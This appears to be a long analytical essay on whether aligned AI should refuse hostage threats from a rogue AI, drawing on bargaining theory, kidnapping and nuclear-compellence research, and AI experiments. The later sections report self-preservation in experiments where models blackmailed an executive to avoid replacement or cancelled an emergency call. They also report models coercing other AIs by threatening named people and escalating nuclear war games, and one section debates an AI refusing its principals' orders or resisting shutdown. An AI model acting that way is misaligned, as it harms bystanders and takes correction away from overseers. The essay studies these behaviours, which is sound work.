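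In games where both sides can act, the ROSE value averages the results of each side moving first. Diffractor calls it threat-resistant, not threat-proof. If the holder found an action that gained it 10 points and lost the target 100, the target would give up 10 points to prevent it. The holder therefore has a reason to look for schemes that benefit it and happen to endanger people. It could also change its own goals so that it gained a little from killing hostages, but it would then have a real reason to kill them if the target refused.

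A formula helps only if both sides accept it, and a holder that could get 47.5 points under Nash's solution has no obvious reason to accept nothing. Yudkowsky has suggested handling disagreements about fairness by making sure the other side cannot gain by asking for more than a fair share. Suppose the holder would gain 5 points by clearing the land, the target thinks 10 is a fair price, and the holder demands 20. The target could agree with a probability just under one third. The holder would then expect slightly less than 10 points, so it would have done better to ask for 10. If it had asked for 11, the target could have agreed with a probability of nearly five sixths.

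This softens the clash Kokotajlo describes, because a small disagreement about the price leads only to a small risk of disaster. A large disagreement is still terrible for the hostages. At a price of 20, the holder would clear the region about two thirds of the time, and the target would have to let it happen or the holder would learn that the refusals were a bluff.

### When the AI has to obey

The discussion so far has assumed that the aligned AI chooses its own policy. In the opening example, though, it works for people who live elsewhere, and they may want it to give in when they see what is happening in the region. If the AI does what they tell it, it cannot keep to a policy of refusal that they do not share, whichever decision theory it follows. The hostage-holder then has to predict what those people will decide rather than what the AI would choose.

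Even a small chance that the AI's principals would overrule it could be enough to make the threat worthwhile. In the last section's example, the threat was worth making if the target was more than about 21% likely to give in. If the AI always refused but its principals were 30% likely to order it to give in, the hostage holder would still make the threat.

In an exchange with Christiano about strategy-stealing, Wei Dai argued that long-term success against unaligned AIs is fundamentally in tension with corrigibility, which there meant respecting what users want in the short term. People make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially when unaligned AIs can take advantage. The exchange was not about hostages, but extending the argument to them is a fairly natural inference. If refusing is the right policy, an order given mid-crisis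 to meet the demand is the kind of mistake Dai had in mind, and one the hostage-taker is trying to provoke.

Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, rather than what they might say at a given moment. An AI that followed reflective preferences could refuse to pay if its principals had thought the matter through beforehand and decided to refuse. Dai then pointed out that such an AI might also resist people's actual attempts to shut it down, if it believed that on reflection they would want it to keep running. Corrigibility, as MIRI researchers originally defined it, was supposed to prevent such resistance.

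A policy of ignoring threats would be hard to live with in a hostage crisis. With ten million people in danger, the aligned AI would be ignoring its principals' direct orders and telling them they would thank it later. To them, it would look much like an AI that had stopped caring about people and wanted to keep its computing power. The principals might also have good reasons to give in. They might have learned, for example, that the hostage-taker was stubborn, or that it really did want the land, which would make its demand closer to a trade than to extortion.

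The principals could instead choose a policy of refusing themselves and give up the power to change it, for example by building an AI that obeys them about everything except ransoms. But this is the kind of early commitment that worries Kokotajlo, and they could not correct it if they had misjudged what sort of hostage holder they would face. Governments that announce they never pay ransoms generally keep the power to pay one.

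A partial restriction might deter some holders. If an order to pay needed the agreement of several people, or took effect only after a delay, the chance of an override might fall from 30% to 15%, and the holder in the example would no longer gain by making the threat. But if the holder thought it could double its demand without making payment any less likely, it would need only about an 11% chance of success, so a 15% chance would be enough to make the threat worthwhile.

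## What kidnapping and nuclear threats show

Governments have tried refusing hostage-takers' demands for half a century. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan, and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard a broadcast of his remarks and, hours later, killed two Americans and a Belgian. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) traces the American policy of making no concessions to terrorists back to Nixon's remarks.

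Other governments have kept paying ransoms, which allows a rough comparison with the United States. An AI that refuses hostage-takers' demands relies on them to foresee its refusal and leave its people alone. If human kidnappers respond to refusal in the same way, they should take fewer Americans than they would if the United States paid.

### Does refusing prevent kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) concludes that giving in encourages more kidnappings. It compares the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they never pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, such as France, Italy and Switzerland. Eight of the ten belong to the EU, so the last two groups overlap heavily. The paper's model estimates how often terrorists kidnap each group's citizens and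 how much that rate rises after kidnappers have won concessions. It also allows the rates to change abruptly at dates inferred from the data.

Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. Todd Sandler described the result as trading one for one (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*), because each hostage a government gets back by giving in leads to roughly one more kidnapping.

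In the worked example, the aligned AI should refuse unless the holder would threaten a known refuser more than 75% as often as a known payer. If conceding raises the rate of kidnapping by 64% to 87%, a refuser faces 53% to 61% as many kidnappings as a payer, so the AI should refuse. If conceding raises the rate by 26% to 57%, the range is 64% to 79%, which falls on both sides of the threshold. If conceding has no effect, the AI should pay. This assumes that a hostage-holding AI would respond to a target's policy about as much as human kidnappers do, and that the estimates approximate the difference between always paying and always refusing.

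They are not quite that comparison, because no group of countries always did either. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions for hostages of each nationality, as Brandt and colleagues counted them:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

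Before 2001, the United States had the highest rate of concessions, although it was the country best known for refusing them. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions to free Americans, and that the United States made others in secret. After 2001, the United States made concessions less often than the "payers", as expected, but even the payers gave kidnappers something in fewer than a quarter of recorded cases. Horner counts 84 American victims since 2001, so the American rate of 10.7% seems to rest on about nine concessions in thirteen years.

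Horner also writes that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay, which misdescribes the figure. The 87% is the model's estimate of how many more kidnappings Americans and Britons would have faced if their governments had not mostly refused to pay.

### The evidence on the other side

Other researchers have looked for an effect of refusing to pay ransoms and found none. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the think tank New America, counted 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. The report found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a West Point study of kidnappings by jihadist groups, found no discernible rise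 in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accuses France of paying.

Raw counts like these are weak evidence too. Nobody knows how many Americans or Italians were within a kidnapper's reach in a given year, so, as Jenkins suggests, a country might top the list only because its citizens travel and work everywhere. Sandler thinks Americans will be the most frequent victims whatever their government does, because terrorists want the publicity, and that conceding would make things worse. The counts also vary a lot with the definitions and years used. New America's figure of 225 Americans includes victims of pirates and covers three more years than the 84 in Horner's account.

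Kidnappers may also not know whom they are taking. Loertscher and Milton think many kidnappings are opportunistic, and that nationality affects what happens to hostages but not who becomes one. Jenkins writes that in some countries criminal gangs grab anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorist groups. A government's ransom policy can't deter kidnappers who learn their victim's nationality only afterwards. Al Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa worked in former French territory, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. This could produce the pattern Brandt and colleagues attribute to ransoms, since the estimated rises for European countries begin in 2006 and 2008, around the time al Qaeda's North African branch was taking shape.

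Secret payments make the groups even harder to separate. Gilbert (2018) writes in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* that there is significant evidence that countries break their promises not to pay, and that France, Spain and Switzerland are reportedly the worst offenders in Europe. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a New York Times count of at least $125 million paid to al Qaeda and its affiliates since 2008. Kim, George and Sandler (2021) describe the largest recent dataset in *Introducing Transnational Terrorist Hostage Event (TTHE) Data Set, 1978 to 2018*. It covers 1,974 hostage incidents but draws on media reports, so if a government pays and journalists never find out, the case will look like one where the government refused and the hostage was freed anyway.

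*Negotiating with Terrorists* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Moderate rates of successful negotiation were followed by more terrorism, but higher rates tended to be followed by less, with the turning point at around 20%. That is close to the rates in the table for the countries that reportedly pay. The study measured terrorism in general, so its result doesn't directly contradict Brandt and colleagues. But it suggests that the worst policy may be to refuse most of the time and give in occasionally, which is roughly what an AI would do if its principals sometimes overruled its refusals.

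Jenkins finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. He admits to being on "soft ground", but his cases are fairly persuasive. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped in June 1970, and eventually 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom they kidnapped that December. Argentina's government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas turned to companies, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's could get that much from one kidnapping.

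### Would an AI respond more or less than a kidnapper?

Much of what weakens deterrence against kidnappers would not apply to an AI. Jenkins writes that kidnappers might ignore a policy of refusal because they don't know about it, don't believe it, or don't care. An AI that had occupied a region of ten million people would surely know which government or rival AI wanted them alive, and would probably have studied how that party had treated earlier demands. It may be more responsive to a policy of refusal than any kidnapper, so the null results from opportunistic kidnappings are poor evidence that it would ignore one.

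Convincing hostage takers that a government will not make concessions is a harder problem. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon, and the captors took more people as they released others, keeping what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages. In 1985 hijackers in Lebanon demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners in Israel. Israel freed some during the talks while denying any connection, and freed 700 more after the last hostages were released. The United States could keep its policy of refusing concessions because Israel gave the hijackers what they wanted. When authorities did free hostages without a deal, terrorists elsewhere assumed that someone had paid. An AI system holding hostages might not make that mistake if it could read its target's communications, but it would also find any secret payment.

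Democracies find it hard to keep a no-concessions policy. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, asked 301 Americans whether the government should never concede to terrorist demands. Support was only moderate, averaging about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. In later experiments, telling people about the benefits of conceding made them more willing to concede. During a crisis, the public knows who would benefit from a concession but not who the future victims would be. Mertes and colleagues also note that France, Germany and Italy paid millions in ransoms shortly after the G8 countries promised in 2013 not to. The people an aligned AI works for would feel the same pressure, and a hostage-taker could increase it by broadcasting pictures from the region.

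Kidnappers who don't care about the policy usually want something other than the ransom, such as publicity, recruits, a government in crisis, or an excuse to kill. An AI that wants only computing power has no use for most of these, and refusal would deny it what it wants. But Jenkins also lists using hostages as shields against military attack. An AI trying to protect its servers would have reason to do this, and it works whether or not anybody pays.

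AI hostage-taking would differ from kidnapping most in the number of encounters. Refusing a kidnapper's demands helps when it discourages the next kidnapper, and many people kidnap for money. In some years kidnappers in Colombia alone took more than 2,000 people. Perhaps only one AI, or a handful, would ever be able to hold millions hostage. If there is only one and no others are watching, refusing can only protect people from that AI's later demands. Those demands may be the worst part of the problem, since the same AI can come back stronger, as Brazil's kidnappers did within months. The evidence on escalation by the same kidnappers should therefore apply to AI better than the evidence on deterring others.

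Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their gangs does more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on ransoms, and this is one of RAND's firmest findings. Kidnappings fell in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina by the mid-1970s, although the three governments had followed different policies on concessions. All three states had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, but ordinary kidnapping for ransom is still uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

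An aligned AI with three times its opponent's computing power might try the same thing by paying to free the ten million hostages and then attacking the holder. Brazil did something similar when it followed each release of prisoners with a crackdown on the groups involved. This works only if the hostages can get out of the holder's reach, and people threatened with a virus cannot.

### What happens to the hostages

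Refusing kidnappers' demands seems to be bad for current hostages, whatever it does for future victims. New America found that 81% of non-British EU hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists executed 47% of the Americans they held and 12% of other Westerners. They describe two aid workers whom the same militants kidnapped together in Syria in March 2013. The Italian, Federico Motka, was released after 14 months, and Islamic State beheaded the Briton, David Haines, four months later.

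Islamic State's prisoners in Syria come closest to a fair comparison, because the same group held them in the same place. Fourteen of the 16 hostages from continental Europe went free, while three of the four Americans were murdered and the fourth died in captivity.

Ransoms do not explain the whole difference. Jihadists had particular reasons to kill Americans, whose country was at war with them, and Jenkins thinks this hostility was a major factor. Jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other captors killed 6%. But Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists also regard France as an enemy, and French hostages came home far more often. New America found that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its data came after France tried to get tougher in 2010. At least five of those 12 were connected with rescue attempts or threats of them, so the deaths may have had more to do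 with raids than with refusing to pay.

Sandler estimates that each concession leads to one more kidnapping. Suppose, very crudely, that the death rates mean a hostage has a 47% chance of being killed if the target refuses and a 12% chance if it pays, and that refusing leads to no more kidnappings. Paying then saves about a third of a life at first. But if every payment brings another kidnapping and the target pays each time, total expected deaths pass 0.47 with the fourth hostage and keep rising, and the target also loses the ransoms. If each payment brought only half a kidnapping on average, total expected deaths would never exceed 0.24, and paying would save lives however long it went on. Whether paying saves lives therefore depends almost entirely on how many kidnappings each payment causes, which researchers dispute.

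Jenkins also describes a worse risk for governments that refuse to pay. A group that holds people of several nationalities may kill those whose government won't pay, to put pressure on the governments that might. An AI that held two populations, one belonging to a target that refused its demands and one to a target that wavered, would have the same incentive to kill people from the first.

Most hostages survive, though. Gilbert reports that more than 90% of Colombia's 40,000 hostages came home, as did 85% of al Qaeda's. Professional kidnappers need families to expect a release, and families learn from thousands of past cases whether to expect one. Professional negotiators and insurers also handle kidnappings. Jenkins once worked for a firm that responded to a new one about every two weeks. An AI making its first demand would have no such record to support its promises, and its target would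 have nobody experienced to call.

A kidnapper's inexperience can also be dangerous. In 1981 the Venice branch of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped an industrial executive and killed him after 47 days. According to Jenkins, the branch's leader knew how to plan a kidnapping but had no idea how to negotiate an end to one, so he resorted to murder. When the same branch kidnapped the American general James Dozier, Italian commandos rescued him on the 42nd day. A capable AI could be in a similar position if it was good at seizing a region but bad at bargaining.

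Whether a kidnapper kills also depends on what would happen to him afterward. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* contrasts kidnappers in hiding, who could kill their hostages and disappear, with hostage-takers in a surrounded building, who could not. The AI with drones over a region is more like the hostage-takers in the building, since everyone knows where it is and its opponent has stronger forces. An AI hiding on scattered servers with a virus is more like the kidnappers in hiding. It would also lack a human kidnapper's fear of prison or death, as long as some copies of it were safe.

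### Populations at risk

Kidnappers hold a few people hostage, and nuclear states do the same to whole populations. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), the classic account of how this works, distinguishes taking something by force from getting it by threatening to hurt people. An army that can occupy a province doesn't need its people's cooperation, but a state that can only hurt them needs someone to give in. Its power to hurt is most useful before the harm is done.

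According to Schelling, for most of history an army had to win the war before it could do the most harm to the enemy's civilians. With nuclear missiles, each superpower could destroy the other's cities without winning a battle, and neither could protect its own. Schelling had earlier compared this to the ancient custom of exchanging hostages, in which rulers kept the peace by placing family members in each other's custody. An AI with an engineered virus could also kill a population without first defeating its defenders, but the aligned AI would hold no hostages in return.

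In Schelling's account, the American garrison in West Berlin made the threat of American retaliation more believable by putting soldiers in danger. A few thousand troops could not have stopped a Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it hard for any American president to stay out of the war. An aligned AI could not get the same effect by stationing copies of itself in a region, since nobody would expect it to start a war over a few lost copies. Its principals could make its threat to retaliate more believable by living there, but they would also become much more useful to an adversary as hostages.

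### Do nuclear threats extract concessions?

Schelling expected compellence to be harder than deterrence. A state that deters can draw a line and leave the next move to its opponent, but a state that compels has to act first, set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough. Giving in to compellence is also visible and humiliating, while a state that has been deterred can say it never meant to attack.

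For decades researchers had little data to test this with. According to *Militarized Compellent Threats*, by the political scientist Todd Sechser, the standard collections of international crises don't separate the two kinds of threat. The paper introduced a dataset that does. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) used it in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* to examine more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

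The raw success rates are starker, at 20% for nuclear-armed states and 32% for the rest, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the pair's later book. The rate was only 16% for nuclear-armed states whose opponents had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states succeeded only 10 times, which implies about 50 attempts. With so few cases, chance could explain most of the gap, so it would be unwise to conclude that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

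Most of these were not threats to use nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, describes the common belief that nuclear weapons give a state leverage even if it never mentions them. Explicit nuclear threats have been rare and usually vague. The data therefore show that owning the weapons doesn't help a state get its way in an ordinary dispute, but they show much less about what would happen if a state plainly threatened to destroy a city unless its opponent gave something up.

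Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that compellence tends to work when the challenger can seize what it demands or can punish the target without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they are no use for conquest and using them would have serious consequences for their owner.

An AI's hostage threat would probably fail the seizure condition, since an AI that could simply take the computing power wouldn't need hostages. It might meet the other condition, though. A government that destroyed a city over a minor dispute could expect retaliation, the loss of its allies and outrage at home. An AI that didn't care about people would have no public to answer to, and if it also had safe copies and nothing its opponents could easily destroy, carrying out the threat might do it almost no harm. The finding that nuclear weapons are poor tools for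 compelling opponents is no reassurance about such an AI, because the explanation for it doesn't apply. The explanation applies much better to the holder in the running example, which would face a war with a stronger opponent.

Another reason for caution is that no state since 1945 has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that refused its demands. Many kidnappings show what happens when a refusal goes wrong, but there are no comparable nuclear cases.

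### Kroenig, selection and surprise

In the same issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached an apparently opposite conclusion. "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. Defending the result on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig called it strong and unambiguous and said it held up in a wide variety of tests. CNAS (2014) lists his article and Sechser and Fuhrmann's among the most widely discussed statistical studies in the field.

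Both could be right. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare having nuclear weapons with not having them. Kroenig also counts who prevailed in a crisis, using one of the older datasets that mix deterrent and compellent threats. Some of his winners may therefore have won by deterring an opponent, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may deter.

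Another post on Duck of Minerva describes a deeper problem with comparing success rates. If strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time, the strong states get three times as much with the same success rate. Greater strength may increase the size of the demand without changing how often the target accepts it. A holder of ten million hostages could demand much more than a holder of ten thousand, and might be refused just as often.

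Reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* questioned other choices. States that build nuclear weapons tend to be ambitious or to have dangerous neighbours, so they may pick harder fights than other states do. Kyle Beardsley also doubted some decisions about which state counted as the challenger, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba and the United States demanded their removal, so either could be seen as the challenger. Even the most critical reviewer thought all students of international politics should read the book.

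*Compelling with the Bomb*, by Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser (2024), seems to be the work most relevant to AI. It separates crises that a state could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. A state that sees a crisis coming can back out if its opponent is too strong. The crises that still happen are therefore between well-matched sides, and the balance of weapons predicts little about who will win. A surprised state has no chance to back out, so a large advantage in the ability to do nuclear damage should help the side threatening it. Downes and Glaser find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time, and they keep the distinction between avoidable crises and surprise threats in the published article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*.

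A hostage threat from an AI would probably surprise its target, which might not know that the weapon existed until the demand arrived and might have nothing comparable to threaten in return. Downes and Glaser argue that the power to destroy should win concessions in these circumstances. If they are right, the low average success of nuclear threats understates the danger from an AI. But this part of their argument rests on very few cases.

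An AI's promises are also harder to check. When the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba, the United States could watch them leave from ships and aircraft. A target that met an AI's demand so that it would destroy a virus could not confirm that the AI had deleted every copy of the design. The target may therefore be right to refuse a demand from an AI that it could safely accept from a nuclear state, even if the threat is just as real.

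### Threats meant to keep others away

Sechser and Fuhrmann leave open whether nuclear weapons deter attacks, which is much harder to measure. When no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether a threat prevented it or nobody had planned one. Still, most strategists believe that nuclear weapons have made their owners harder to attack. An AI with stolen servers would probably first want to be left alone, and Shulman's comparison of a rogue AI with a nuclear power fits that demand best.

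The AI would have some of the advantages that Schelling says a deterrer has. It wouldn't need to set a deadline, and a government could comply by doing nothing and describe this as patience. The government wouldn't have to hand anything over, so the AI wouldn't immediately become stronger. But a nuclear state that deters an invasion is usually defending what it already has, whereas a rogue AI would be using the time to build its robots and factories.

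Nuclear deterrence also depends on both sides being afraid, and Shulman doubts that fear would restrain an AI with safe copies elsewhere. Such an AI might let a confrontation continue longer than any president would, so a government could be badly wrong to expect it to back down at the last moment, as human leaders have done.

Kidnappers have also used hostages as a deterrent. In Lebanon in the 1980s, according to John Parachini's foreword to the review by Jenkins, holding foreigners protected the captors from American retaliation. Before the 1985 hijackers released their last hostages, the United States promised not to retaliate against Lebanon for the hijacking. The hijackers had to trust that promise, because they could not enforce it once the hostages were home. An AI that doubted such a promise would have a reason never to release its hostages.

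## Experiments: do current AI models make threats or give in to them?

The evidence on how an AI would behave in a hostage crisis comes mostly from simulations. Researchers give a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a role, a goal and a way to hurt someone, and record what it does. A simulated office is a poor guide to what a future AI with drones over a city would do, but it can show whether today's models make threats or give in to them.

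### Threats to avoid being replaced

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known of these experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. The legal scholar Peter Salib describes the setup in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Anthropic told each of 16 models that it was a company's email agent, able to read the archive and send messages. From the emails, the model learned that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace the model at five o'clock that day. In some versions it also learned that Kyle's colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind.

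Five leading models from five companies tried to blackmail Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs, with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 at 96%. When the models faced no threat of replacement, none of them blackmailed anyone.

Kyle was both the person under threat and the person deciding whether to give in, like the president whom an AI could threaten with assassination in Shulman's scenario. If Kyle wiped the model at five o'clock, it could not send anything afterward, so he had reason to believe the threat only if the model had arranged for the messages to go out without it. The blackmail rates count attempts, so they don't capture this weakness, and they don't show whether a real Kyle would have given in or whether the models would have kept quiet if he had.

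In one run, Kyle assured Claude Opus 4 that its replacement would have the same priorities. The model wrote in its private reasoning that this "cannot be verified" and blackmailed him. An AI holding hostages might reject a government's offer of safe passage for the same reason, which would make the crisis hard to end even if the offer were sincere.

In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

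Letting Kyle die was not hostage-taking, because his death itself stopped the replacement and the model had nobody to bargain with. The result still bears on whether a model would carry out a threat against a hostage. A test of bargaining would have had to let the model withhold the alert until somebody called off the replacement.

### Was the choice too contrived?

The most common objection is that Anthropic left the models only two options, to accept replacement or to hurt someone. Salib agrees, and accepts that many models would have tried persuasion first without the emails about Kyle's stubbornness. This does not reassure him much, because the models did choose harm when they had little else to try.

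The objection is stronger against predictions about office software than against predictions about hostage crises, because an AI that takes hostages to save its servers probably also has few alternatives. But it would have some that Anthropic's models lacked, such as copying itself elsewhere or offering a government something useful.

Another objection is that the prompts pushed the models towards misconduct. Researchers in an earlier experiment had told models that nothing mattered except their goal. Anthropic used milder wording, and in some versions gave the model no goal at all, yet the models still misbehaved at high rates. They also misbehaved when nothing threatened them. In a further test, a rival firm asked for confidential plans that would advance the model's assigned goal, and the researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing. All 16 models leaked the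 plans, at rates from 4% to 100%. An AI may therefore act against people even when its survival is not at stake.

The models may also have noticed that they were being tested, especially in the server-room scenario. When Anthropic prompted them to consider this, they misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected the scenario was fake. That suggests that the real rates could be higher than the measured ones. They could also be lower, if a model is less restrained when it thinks nothing is real. I would trust the server-room figures least as a forecast, since few situations look more like a test.

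### Threatening a person to move another AI

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a hostage experiment between AIs. The researchers know of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents. In three of their scenarios, one AI needed another AI to approve its work. The work always contained a real fault, such as a security flaw in code, so a competent reviewer should have rejected it. The researchers told the first AI to coerce the reviewer into approving the work and gave it tools for doing so.

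Some of the tools could hurt the reviewer, for example by filing complaints that would trigger a formal review of its position. Others could hurt a person. In one scenario, that person was Dr Mara Ellison, an early-career scientist whose tenure depended on the paper under review. In another, Grok 4.20 warned the reviewer that any rejection would lead to a personnel department report against Erik Lindström, a product manager. This threat has the demand, third party and conditional harm of a hostage situation, although the harm is to a career and not a life.

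The table shows what happened in 1,800 runs with each model. Without any pressure, the reviewers approved about 8% of the faulty work.

| Model told to coerce | Runs with a threat | Runs using a tool that could harm a named person | Runs ending in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 65% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 91% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 24% | 19% |
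| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Four of the six models made threats readily when told to. They also often harmed the target immediately, without waiting for a final refusal. The researchers had set up the tools so that Schelling's method of splitting a threat into small steps would work. An attacker could file one complaint, let the reviewer see the alert, and then threaten to file another.

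The two Claude models almost never made a threat. Sonnet 4.6 refused the assignment in 95% of runs, while Opus 4.6 refused in only 26% and otherwise mostly argued its case. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had a 96% blackmail rate, but the experiments differ too much to show that the problem has gone away. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, the models were protecting themselves or their goals, and nobody had told them to blackmail Kyle. Smith and colleagues measured whether a model would coerce on instruction. A misaligned AI would coerce for its own reasons, so a model's refusal to coerce on request is only weak evidence about what it would do if it were misaligned.

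### Did the threats work?

Threats worked badly. Telling a model to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. Part of that gain may come from the experiment's design, since reviewers under pressure had up to four chances to approve, while runs without pressure ended at the reviewer's first decision. Claude Opus 4.6, which made no threats, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which nearly always made them.

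About 86% of the runs that contained a threat ended in rejection. In 80% of those rejections the reviewer pointed out the coercion, and in 77% it stated that the threat had no bearing on its decision. It did so even when this put the named person at risk. Reviewers that approved after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments that came with the threats may have persuaded these reviewers, or may have given them a way to back down without admitting it, as human governments often prefer to do.

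I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than that current models would refuse hostage threats in general. The reviewer's job was to judge whether the work met a written policy, and in the code-review scenario that policy made business pressure irrelevant. Nobody had asked the reviewer to look after Dr Ellison. In the notation of the game-theory section, L was close to zero, so the reviewer had little to gain by giving in. An aligned AI whose purpose is to protect people would have much more to lose by refusing.

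The experiment also cannot show whether refusing deters threats, because the attackers had instructions to coerce reviewers even if they expected refusal. Like the stubborn hostage-holders in the decision-theory section, they kept threatening reviewers that were never going to give in.

In a different scenario, models did give in to threats. Two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users as equals, with no policy that specified the right answer. An assistant told to coerce got its preferred time in about 54% of runs, up from 3%, but about 45% of runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides.

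The average combines very different results for different targets. When Kimi K2.6 pressed Google's Gemma 4 for a calendar slot, it nearly always got the time it wanted. When Gemini 3.1 Pro pressed Claude Sonnet 4.6, it got nothing in any of 100 runs, because Sonnet offered a compromise and Gemini usually held out for more. An attacker that could tell the two targets apart would have threatened only Gemma. Only a calendar slot was at stake, so these results are weak evidence of what either model would do with ten million lives at stake. But they do show that models of the same generation can differ as much in their response to threats as the French and American governments do over ransoms.

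### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Studies from 2024 had already found that language models escalated in simpler war games and acted more aggressively than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

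Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes pushed a leader's nuclear-level choice a few steps higher, and only that leader knew the escalation was accidental.

In every game, at least one model threatened the other with nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

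In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time if the action was at least a tactical nuclear strike. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

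A simpler explanation is the game's rules. The side that took the more aggressive action each turn generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Conceding therefore meant losing territory for nothing in return, except perhaps a lower chance of disaster. Victory did not depend on how many people died. The game gave players no reason to care about the hostages, so a player that refused to back down was not sacrificing hostages it cared about.

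One exchange came very close to the hostage case. In a game over resources with a deadline, Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against the other state's "population centers" unless GPT-5.2 stopped all its operations. The threat doesn't seem to have worked, since GPT-5.2 won the game. GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians in return, and when it used nuclear weapons itself, it said it was avoiding cities.

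That looks like the asymmetry Christiano worried about, where one side uses threats that the other won't. But it is weak evidence, because it is a single exchange and both models were playing parts that Payne had written. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a doctrine of massive retaliation.

### Whether the models kept their word

Payne compared what the models announced with what they then did. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements in about three quarters of turns, and Gemini did in about half. Payne did not test ransoms, but these results are relevant to how far a target could trust a hostage holder.

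Claude's record is more worrying. At low levels of escalation it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once the game reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would. An opponent that judged Claude by its early behaviour would have believed its promises of restraint just when they became unreliable. A hostage holder with the same habit could release a few people on schedule, collect a large payment and then break its word.

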